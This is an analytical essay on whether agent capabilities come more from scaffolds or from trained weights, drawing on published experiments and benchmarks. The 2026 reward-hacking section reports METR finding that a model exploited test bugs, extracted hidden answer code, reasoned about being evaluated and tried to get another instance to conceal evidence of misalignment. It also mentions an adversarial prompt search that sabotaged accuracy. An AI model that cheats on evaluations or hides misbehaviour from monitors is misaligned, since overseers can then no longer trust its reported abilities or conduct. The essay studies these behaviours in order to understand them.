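Oliver Habryka, who runs online forums on AI safety, raised the main objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He doubted that the agents of 2023 fitted the description. He said that AutoGPT did not really work, and that he knew of almost no task on which splitting the problem among separate model calls beat good prompting. Another commenter cited Voyager, a scaffolded agent that plays Minecraft, as a counterexample, because its designers had shown that removing its components hurt performance. Habryka accepted the example but still guessed that OpenAI would build such an agent with a lot of reinforcement learning and some scaffolding that mattered little.

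Habryka predicted that developers would train models in complicated, game-like environments to plan over long periods, and that the planning would move inside the network. The resulting systems would still be language model agents, but without the readable decomposition that Christiano counted on. Habryka thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop if people want to align it.

Christiano replied that he had meant better scaffolding, not end-to-end training. He expected the bitter lesson to apply strongly to end-to-end training. He predicted that models trained by reinforcement learning on task results would still reason in steps that people could at least superficially follow, and would use tools through human interfaces. He gave a 50% chance that splitting up a task, with each part hidden from the others, would obviously help by about as much as chain of thought does. He guessed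 that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to performance.

The last guess was wrong, since R1-Zero and o3 gained far more than a marginal amount from reinforcement learning. The prediction about readable steps and human tools has been more accurate. Programming agents still write out commands, although R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. The evidence for splitting up tasks is modest so far. Subagents gave Anthropic only a small gain in its search tests. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that handing work to subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 88.8 to 91.9 on a test of command-line work. That removes more than a quarter of the remaining failures, but the gain is much smaller than what reasoning added to R1-Zero.

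Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about where capabilities would end up than their exchange suggests. Christiano's preferred plan was to use chain of thought and decomposition to get better results than the model could produce alone, and then distil those results back into the model. For that step, he favoured rewarding an action according to an overseer's evaluation of it, regardless of its actual consequences. He thought this would be about as safe as imitation and more likely to be competitive. In this plan, capabilities end up in the weights, and the scaffold supplies training signals that people have reason to trust.

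Nadav Brandes wrote *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* in 2024, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The post distinguishes whether a system combines many model calls from whether open-ended reinforcement learning has trained the underlying model to solve hard problems. Brandes considered systems that combine calls relatively safe only if the model had not been trained this way. Such training rewards a model's written reasoning for leading to the right answer, whether or not it describes how the model got there.

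A commenter replied that, for any given level of capability, he would prefer a weaker text generator that reasons visibly to a stronger one that does more of its reasoning inside the network. Brandes rejected the comparison, arguing that the priority should be to avoid dangerous levels of capability and that reinforcement learning is a way to reach them. His answer also applies to Christiano's argument. A developer who finds a better scaffold usually puts the strongest available model in it, rather than switching to a weaker model to keep total capability constant, so the safety advantage at equal capability may never appear.

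### Replies to the bitter lesson

Cotton-Barratt took the bitter lesson seriously and conceded that a scaffolded agent optimised purely for performance would be unlikely to stay transparent, since its components might find more efficient ways to communicate than human language. But he thought readable designs could also make use of more computation. Software could test designs that a language model proposed and people could understand, instead of searching through every possible scaffold. This might even be faster, because the knowledge contained in language would narrow the search to structures likely to work. He compared this approach to evolution, which can keep a foundation such as DNA, even if it isn't optimal, and vary what is built on it.

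This reply fits Sutton's own position, which covers search as well as learning. But it addresses the worry about scaffolds better than it addresses Habryka's point. Searching over readable scaffolds keeps the scaffold readable, but it does nothing about planning that reinforcement learning has moved into the model.

Cotton-Barratt also suggested that researchers could make transparency a condition of the search and accept some loss of efficiency. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 was a small example of this trade. It made the text easier to read, but not necessarily a true account of the model's reasons. He proposed translation tools in case machines develop their own language. For systems whose thoughts people cannot understand, he imagined a chain of auditors, starting with people, in which each checks a slightly more capable system. The chain would be only as reliable as its weakest auditor,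 and he offered it as a long-term possibility rather than a worked-out method.

### Reward hacking in 2026

The team whose findings Christiano wanted published has since become METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do. In June 2026, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tests as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

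METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested that way. METR defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of what the model can do depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

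| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, but METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions. Buntz reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its documentation.

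This fits badly with Christiano's expectation that agents could become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, yet its cheating was already bad enough to spoil the measurement. Christiano did not define the threshold, so a model that completes 11-hour tasks half the time could arguably count as about as useful as a person in some jobs. His claim that agents would avoid steps people consider unacceptable is harder to defend, because the model used strategies that were against the tasks' rules.

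Christiano's conditional claim has held up better than his forecast. The claim was about agents whose parts imitate human steps, and he expected progress to come mainly from assembling such parts. Developers instead trained the models heavily on results, as Habryka had predicted. METR did not trace the cheating to any particular kind of training. Nobody has tested Christiano's claim directly by comparing two equally capable systems, one with a weaker model and a richer scaffold.

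The METR results are more damaging to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who expected a goal written in plain language to rule out such shortcuts. They also argued that the model inside an agent could not easily pursue aims of its own, because nobody tells it that its outputs control anything. But scaffolds now routinely begin by giving the model a list of its tools, and METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did anticipate part of the outcome, writing that money would flow to agents trained by reinforcement learning if language agents underperformed them.

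They also argued that a model could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The evidence for this is mixed. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI caught these attempts, which supports the idea that readable channels help, but its report cannot include any that it missed.

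METR found the overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its policy of not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. Such monitoring is close to the read access that Cotton-Barratt hoped for, but it has the problem he warned about. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection, and that a test before release cannot show whether they had done so or actually behaved better.

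## The case for scaffolds as the cheaper place to improve a system

Two arguments for keeping capabilities in code and text are that people can read them and that improving them takes less time and computation. A developer can rewrite a prompt or a program in an afternoon, check the logs to see what changed, and keep the result when a better model comes out. Retraining needs access to the weights and enough computation to adjust them, and someone has to repeat it for the next model.

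Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this case in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, where they observed that the best AI results increasingly came from "compound" systems. *45. Compound AI systems*, a summary of their post in the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, defines these as systems with multiple interacting parts, such as repeated model calls, retrievers or outside tools. It gives faster revision as a reason for building them, and reports that 60% of language-model applications used some form of retrieval. In the version that AIhub republished, Zaharia and colleagues argue that clever engineering can produce leading results without larger training runs, and that compound systems will probably be the best way to get such results in future. They also mention an uneven comparison from the time, in which one system's score came from calling its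 model 32 times while GPT-4 was called once.

Two years later, Alex Zhang, a researcher at MIT, went further in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026). He accepts that betting on larger networks was right for the first half of the decade and says scaling isn't dead. But he thinks models are now so good that people severely underuse them, and that a clever scaffold can produce a state-of-the-art system without expensive training. He also points out that a language model was originally just a probabilistic function from text to text, which doesn't have to be a single network, so a scaffold that takes in text and returns text qualifies too. He expects the "language models" of the near future to be what people now call scaffolds.

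The definition doesn't settle where a system's ability comes from, because the score still depends on both w and h. Zhang presents the rest as a bet based on intuition. He complains that people can compare products such as Claude Code and Codex only by "vibes", which also makes it hard to check how much unused ability current models have.

### Who can make the change

An essay published by O'Reilly in the summer of 2026 focuses more on control. Developers used to be able to find and edit a model's personality and defaults. According to Drew Breunig, whom the essay credits with the observation, more of this behaviour is in the weights with each new frontier model, where nobody outside the company can see or change it. The essay compares the result to a rented appliance. Breunig describes the training that causes this as "trading diversity for reliability". A lazy request for a website now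 produces something decent, but everyone gets much the same fonts and cards.

The essay's historical precedent is Apache, a 1990s web server that let anyone add extensions without permission and became far more popular than the more integrated products of Netscape and Microsoft. Addy Osmani, who co-chairs a conference for the essay's publisher, adds that the people he works with constantly rewrite the scaffold, but almost none of them change the weights.

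This complaint applies mostly to closed models, because outsiders can retrain a model whose weights are public. Breunig has started using two such models, GLM and Kimi, because they take direction better inside a custom scaffold. His preference also shows a limit of scaffolds. Developers can write any instruction into one, but how closely the system follows it depends on training.

### Recursive Language Models

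Zhang's example of an underused model comes from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). A recursive language model, or RLM, is a scaffold for inputs that are too long or too dense for a model to handle in one prompt. It stores the input as a variable in a programming session that runs code piece by piece and keeps the results. The top-level model, called the root, never has to read the whole input.

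Suppose the input is a list of 1,000 questions and the user wants every pair that belongs to the same category. The scaffold first gives the root model only the length of the input, a short extract from its start and instructions for accessing the rest. The root might print a few lines to check the format. It could then write a loop that sends each question to a separate model call to get its category and stores the reply in another variable. The list contains 499,500 possible pairs, but the loop needs only 1,000 calls, because ordinary code can match the labels afterwards. After each piece of code runs, the scaffold adds only a short extract of any printed output to the root's prompt. When the code sets a variable named Final, the scaffold stops and returns its value, which can therefore be longer than anything the model could write in one response.

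An ordinary agent has to write out each request to a subagent, so it can delegate only a few tasks. In a recursive language model (RLM), a few lines of code can launch thousands of model calls, and with deeper recursion each call can open its own session.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5 as the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls inside the loops. Their main comparisons included an agent that repeatedly summarises its input and a programming agent called OpenCode.

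| GPT-5 system | CodeQA: questions about a code repository | BrowseComp-Plus: research across 1,000 documents | OOLONG: counts over nearly every line | OOLONG-Pairs: answers over nearly every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
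| OpenCode with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Once OpenCode had the input in a file, it did slightly better than the RLM on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, so most of the gain on those tasks came from keeping the text out of the prompt. The recursive calls mattered more for the two OOLONG tasks. The pairs task is the best evidence for Zhang's claim that people underuse models. Its 32,000 tokens fit easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000, yet the model alone scored close to zero. With the scaffold it scored 58, even though a smaller model handled the delegated calls.

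The same design was less reliable on long reasoning problems. It raised GPT-5.2's overall score on the LongCoT-mini benchmark from 38.7 to 50.6, but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6 and its computer science score from 40.4 to 11.0. When the team added hints on how to split up each kind of problem, the overall score reached 65.6 and both losses disappeared. So part of the gain depended on human knowledge about the tasks, and Sutton expected gains from such knowledge to plateau.

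Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to work this way. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, struggled as an RLM. They trained it by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 successful sessions in which a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder, acted as the root on a separate set of tasks. They focused on teaching it to manage the programming session and launch calls, because answering a delegated question is much like other reasoning tasks. Its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28.3%, and its runs became more than three times faster because it made fewer mistakes. The team also trained a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on inputs of 64,000 tokens, and its improvement carried over to a harder version of the task with a million tokens.

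A small amount of training can teach a model to use a general scaffold. Both models still used the scaffold after training, so we don't know how much of its function their weights absorbed. The same is true of Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet model.

### The same experience spent on text or on weights

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of improving a system more directly in *GEPA*. GEPA is a program that rewrites the prompts in a compound system without changing the weights. It runs the system on a few training tasks, then gives the transcripts, scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, to a language model that identifies what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.

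GEPA then chooses which version to revise next from those that scored best on at least one validation task, favouring versions that scored best on more tasks. This keeps a prompt that solves one unusual problem available even if its average score is poor. Across four benchmarks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 from always revising the version with the best average score.

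For one search system, the original prompt asked only for a query based on a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA turned it into a page of advice, which included looking for what the first search had missed and not paraphrasing the question. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the next query should be about the region.

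Agrawal and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1-Zero, on the same Qwen3-8B systems. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original score | After GRPO | After GEPA | Attempts in the GEPA budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, multi-document questions | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
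| PUPA, delegating without leaking private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |

A likely reason GEPA is more efficient is that it can learn from everything in the transcript of an attempt, while GRPO learns only from a score. GEPA used most of its attempts to check candidate prompts on the validation set, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts.

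The comparison favours text when attempts are scarce or expensive. It can't show which method would win with much more computation, the condition that matters for Sutton's argument. Agrawal and colleagues mention that other teams often use hundreds of thousands of attempts for GRPO. A one-point gain on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts suggests this training run had barely started to work. They trained only a small set of added weights in the main experiment, but got a similar result when they trained the whole model.

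A later experiment suggests that GRPO's win on the AIME was not due to chance. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to spend a budget on small Qwen models: training, automated scaffold search, and alternating between the two. On search questions, changing the scaffold alone took far fewer attempts to match the best result from training. In mathematics, scaffold search barely helped until the team had trained the weights a little. Advice on what to look up next fits easily into a prompt, but instructions do little for a two-billion-parameter model that can't carry out the mathematics.

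In *SIA*, Hebbar and colleagues made a bolder claim for weights, that weight updates build a "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil". Their system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. Sonnet read the logs and rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled, then chose a reinforcement learning method to train the model.

On a test with 191 kinds of Chinese criminal charge, scaffold changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training raised it to 70.1%. On a GPU program used in protein structure prediction, scaffold changes reduced the running time only to 12,483 microseconds, while training reduced it to 1,017, below the previous best of 1,161. On the third task, removing noise from measurements of gene activity, scaffold changes raised the score from 0.048 to 0.241, and training raised it to 0.289, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

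Hebbar and colleagues did not match the budgets. Training always came second, so its gains include the benefit of extra attempts, and they report no result for training with the original scaffold. For the legal result, the paper also describes running the model's programs against the test cases during training, so some of the 20-point gain may come from fitting the test.

The gene task contradicts the strong form of their claim. The trained model's key discovery was to round the estimated counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. This takes two lines of code, which anybody could have added to the scaffold, even though scaffold search had failed to find them. The GPU result is better evidence for weights, since writing fast code for particular hardware takes many related skills that would be hard to list in a prompt.

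### How an automated search writes a scaffold

GEPA changes only prompts. Other programs rewrite the scaffold's code, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts with a program that can call a model and some tools but has no loop and no strategy for using them.

The search runs this program on training tasks until it has collected several failures, eight in one experiment and four in another. For each failure, it records which functions ran, what they received and returned, and where errors occurred. A strong model reads these records and proposes one revision to fix all the failures. The model can add new functions but can change only existing ones that ran during those failures, with a limit of ten functions in total. It may not write in answers or the identities of particular tasks.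 The search then reruns the failed tasks with the revised program. It replaces solved tasks with new failures and drops a task after five attempts at repair.

A repair can break something that used to work, so the search periodically tests the program on 50 tasks not used for repairs. If the program succeeds less often than the last accepted version, the search restores that version and discards every change since. Li and colleagues use another 50 tasks for the final score.

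Ten rounds of search on BrowseComp-Plus tested what these safeguards contribute. The full method reached 36% on the final tasks. Success was 28% when the search repaired one failure at a time, 22% without the check for lost abilities, and 18% when the search could edit the whole program without records of which functions had run. These were single runs on 50 tasks, so the exact order is uncertain, but the results suggest that tracing failures to particular functions helps the search.

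*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) also identifies diagnosis as the bottleneck, because testing more candidates helps only if the model proposing them understands the failures. It recommends running several independent searches instead of one long one, and keeping a record of earlier edits so that the proposing model doesn't rediscover the same fixes. Full runs of an agent are expensive, so a search gets few steps. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports reaching its best development score on the agent benchmark GAIA2 after 147 attempts, while Meta-Harness, the scaffold search that Kim and colleagues used, took 1,400. Results also depend on luck. The first AutoSaddler search gained more than 10 points over the starting scaffold, but a repeat gained about 7.

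The scaffolds that Li and colleagues obtained were often better than a plain tool-calling loop and much cheaper to run. On WebArena-Verified, which tests agents on websites, the plain loop succeeded on 30.0% of tasks with gpt-oss-120b, 12.7% with gpt-oss-20b and 6.7% with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the new scaffold, all three scored about 45%. Across both benchmarks, the new scaffolds cut model calls by 76% to 92%.

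Such similar scores from models of such different sizes suggest that much of the performance came from the code. The search had added special handlers for the benchmark's shopping, forum and map sites, and the code called gpt-oss-20b fewer than two times per task on average. GPT-5.4, a large model, wrote that code during the search, so some of its knowledge of how to operate websites ended up in a program that a small model could use.

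### Moving a scaffold to another model

A scaffold's text and code can be moved to a different model unchanged. A change to a model's weights can't simply be copied this way, though a developer can reuse the training data, as Brown pointed out. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3-8B and used them with GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company, and the average score rose by 9.00 points. Prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.19 points, so the transferred prompts produced about three quarters of that gain.

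*Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test with a scaffold for web research. Without changes, the scaffold raised scores by 1.4 points on the model Seed-2.1-turbo and 4.0 on GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues developed their web scaffold with gpt-oss-120b before testing it on the two smaller models, so their results are also evidence that a scaffold can transfer between models.

Some scaffolds work less well with a new model because it lacks a skill they require. Letting the delegated calls in an RLM make further calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 65.5 but lowered Qwen3-Coder's from 23.1 to 19.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread to lower-level sessions.

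People who can inspect a portable prompt may still be unable to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. One prompt kept the original instructions and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for its answer instead of filling it in.

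### The costs of keeping capabilities outside

A scaffold's instructions and extra calls use tokens every time the system runs. Zhang and colleagues report an average cost of $0.43 per OOLONG task for the RLM with one level of calls, against $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. The standard deviation was $0.85, because some runs went on far too long while the model struggled to find an answer. They warn that the cost of delegated calls can rise sharply. Their version also runs calls one at a time, which makes some runs slow.

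If training costs C and saves c on each later run, it pays for itself after C/c runs. Suppose training GPT-5 to match the RLM without the scaffold cost $10,000, an invented figure, and saved $0.29 per task. The training would pay for itself after about 34,500 tasks. A company with millions of similar requests would have good reason to train, while a developer with a few hundred would not. This assumes the model stays in use long enough to reach that number. Training does sometimes remove most of a scaffold's token cost.

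A scaffold can make each run cheaper. With gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus, the scaffold that Li and colleagues grew reduced the cost of 50 tasks from $6.70 to $0.87, because ordinary code made decisions that the plain loop had left to the model. These figures exclude the cost of searching for the scaffold, so it has to run often enough for the savings to cover that cost. Hand-written procedures can waste time, however. On the same benchmark, Self-Ask, which breaks a question into follow-up searches, took 522 seconds per task and succeeded on 22% of tasks, while the plain loop took 241 seconds and succeeded on 40%.

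Specialisation also makes scaffolds harder to manage. Li and colleagues grew both of their scaffolds from the same empty program, but one became a research pipeline and the other a collection of handlers for particular websites. Each can move between models, but neither could do the other's job. A company that follows this approach for fifty kinds of work may end up with fifty programs to maintain, and a person or a model must choose among them for each request. Having a person choose makes the system less automatic, while a model may choose the wrong scaffold and send the request through a procedure built for something else.

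## How much scaffolds add, and whether stronger models need them less

Brown expects the gains from scaffolds to disappear as models improve, while Zhang thinks good scaffolds could get far more out of existing models. Both claims are about how much a better scaffold adds when the weights stay the same.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare such gains across tasks. They reviewed published results for five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating training data. Ten points may be much harder to gain on one benchmark than on another, so they converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount. Let f(C) be the score of a model trained with computation C. If an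 improvement raises the score from f(C) to s, its compute-equivalent gain is the factor k for which

f(kC) = s

Most of the improvements in the review raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some raised it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and their evidence predates reasoning models, so these figures don't describe current scaffolds. The unit is still useful because a scaffold's uplift can shrink in points while remaining equivalent to the same increase in computation. Suppose ten times the computation adds 10 points on some benchmark. A scaffold that adds 7 points is then equivalent to 10^0.7, or about 5, times the computation. If progress later slows until ten times the computation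 adds only 5 points, a scaffold that adds 3.5 points is still equivalent to about 5 times the computation.

### The same weights under two scaffolds

During a long programming task, old file listings and test logs can fill a model's context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, studied this with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, limited to a window of only 20,480 tokens. The model attempted 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real software project. In the control condition, the scaffold showed the model the whole conversation in order and ended the run when the conversation no longer fitted, even if the fix was incomplete.

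The treatment condition used the same scaffold with three additions. Once the prompt filled half the context window, fixed rules cut all but the latest four tool results down to their beginning and end. When the scaffold detected stalled work, such as the same command repeatedly failing in the same way, it prompted the model to try something else. A few safeguards handled predictable problems such as oversized setup output. None of these additions required another model call. The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72. The model solved 34 tasks only with the additions and 5 only without them.

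With a window of 43,008 tokens, the difference narrowed to 87 tasks with the additions and 76 without. With 262,144 tokens, which hardly any run filled, it disappeared, at 101 with the additions and 102 without. The additions therefore recovered 29 of the 59 tasks lost with the smallest window, or about half, but did not make the model better at programming in general. That fraction is rough because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times.

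Some of the gain came from the treatment runs doing more work. Control runs often stopped early and used 37.8 million prompt tokens in total, compared with 80.7 million for the treatment. Per solved task, the control used about 0.9 million and the treatment about 1.1 million. Lewis presents the result as the effect of the whole package, not as a comparison at equal computation. The same settings also helped three other open models without retuning. One of them, Devstral, went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

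A larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

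GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, gained more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two scaffolds on the benchmark's semi-private games. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

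| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Uplift (points) | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results under each scaffold, and they come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the uplift is at least 35.9 points. More computation can't explain the uplift, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort that Astra solved under both scaffolds.

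TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, under which Astra scored 62.7%. The new weights therefore account for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the change of scaffold accounts for the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%.

OpenAI's two settings preserve work the model has already done and contain no advice about the games. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained, so part of the uplift may reflect how poorly the Standard scaffold suits them. ARC Prize still uses that scaffold to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both setups. More recently, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claimed that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored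 99.95% with its product. The model's official score is 30.16%, and the higher figure is not an ARC Prize result.

### Choosing a scaffold and choosing a model

In some tests, the choice of scaffold matters almost as much as the choice of model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark where, with the same prompt and budget, changing the scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with a sparse scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex.

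Ranges like these depend heavily on the worst scaffold tested. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models under seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100 for nine of the models, and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. Under each of the five scaffolds with the highest overall averages, the choice of model made a difference of 11 to 15 points. On this benchmark, the model usually mattered more than the scaffold, unless the scaffold suited the model badly.

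Qwen scored 65.1 under OpenCode and 25.9 under a scaffold called Goose, partly because OpenCode has a tool for reading text files, while Goose expects the model to use the command line. Under Goose, Qwen often called a tool named read or read_file anyway, while other models switched to the command line. In other Goose runs, Qwen worked out what to do but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

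A poorly matched scaffold can lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks that span several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 92.3% under Claude Code and 69.8% under Codex. GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% under all four scaffolds tested, so a comparison run only under Codex would rank it above Opus. *SciWorkBench* (2026) also found that the effect of the scaffold depended on the model: on scientific work, switching between Codex and Claude Code had no consistent effect across four models.

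A single number for the scaffold's effect can't describe results like these. *MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes dividing the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and chance differences between repeated runs. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their results can't separate the interaction from chance.

### Components that interfere with each other

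Developers often assume that each component they add to a scaffold will help or at least do no harm. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using all 32 combinations of five common components: an instruction to plan, a tool, a memory for earlier observations, a format for reasoning, and a prompt to review each step.

On HotpotQA, the tool alone scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs, and all five components together scored 0.177. The ranking was different on elementary mathematics, where the tool, the reasoning format and the review together reached 43% accuracy, compared with 22% for the tool alone and 24% for all five. Liu also calculated each component's Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding it across all the combinations that lacked it. By this measure, the tool added 0.177 on HotpotQA and the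 planning instruction subtracted 0.029.

The interference weakened in stronger models. Reviewing each step had lowered the small model's HotpotQA score, but it raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score from 0.369 to 0.441. With all the components added, the score fell back to 0.372. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the four other components together added only 0.2 percentage points to the score with the tool alone. All these models are small or old by the standards of 2026, and Liu allowed them at most four steps of 256 tokens each, which gives a plan or a review little chance to help.

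*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested stronger models on much longer tasks, the 200 in ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing one. The study started from mini-SWE-agent and added components one at a time for two models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Dedicated file-handling tools raised their scores by 4.57 and 3.54 points respectively, and subagents designed for this kind of task raised them by 5.91 and 4.46. General-purpose subagents lowered both scores, and compressing the context lowered them by 4.86 and 3.85 points.

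All the components together still did best, raising Qwen from 42.88 to 50.25 and DeepSeek from 45.14 to 51.35. So a combination can improve results even if it includes components that are harmful on their own, although Hu and colleagues did not test the full set without the two harmful components.

Hu and colleagues' result for compression seems to contradict that of Lewis, whose scaffold also removed old text. In Lewis's experiment with the small window, runs without this removal ended before the work was done. On ProgramBench, the agents needed precise requirements for a long time, and Hu and colleagues think compression deleted some of them. When Lewis used a wide window, the scaffold's rules removed less text and made no clear difference to how many tasks were solved.

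Hu and colleagues attribute the gain on ProgramBench to better-directed exploration, and most of it does not seem to come from a larger budget. The full scaffold used 16% more prompt tokens and 38% more output tokens with Qwen, and 7% and 13% more with DeepSeek. When the task was to copy jq, a program that processes structured data, the minimal agent ran the original 133 times and passed 24.68% of the tests, while the full scaffold ran it 43 times and passed 68.17%. For the calendar program calcurse, the minimal agent ran the original 3 times before writing its own version and passed 61.74%, while the full scaffold ran it 45 times and passed 75.18%. Hu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, but with Qwen the full scaffold also made it less common overall to run the original very few or very many times.

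Yao and colleagues found that higher spending can accompany worse results. GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much per task under the Nanobot scaffold as under OpenClaw, but it fully completed 24.8% of tasks under Nanobot and 31.0% under OpenClaw.

### Uplift as models improve

Results that Hu and colleagues collected from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard fit Brown's prediction. Switching from the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent to the more elaborate OpenHands added 13.60 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, but only 5.47 to that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. With OpenHands, the older model scored 66.4%, slightly more than the 64.93% the newer one scored with mini-SWE-agent.

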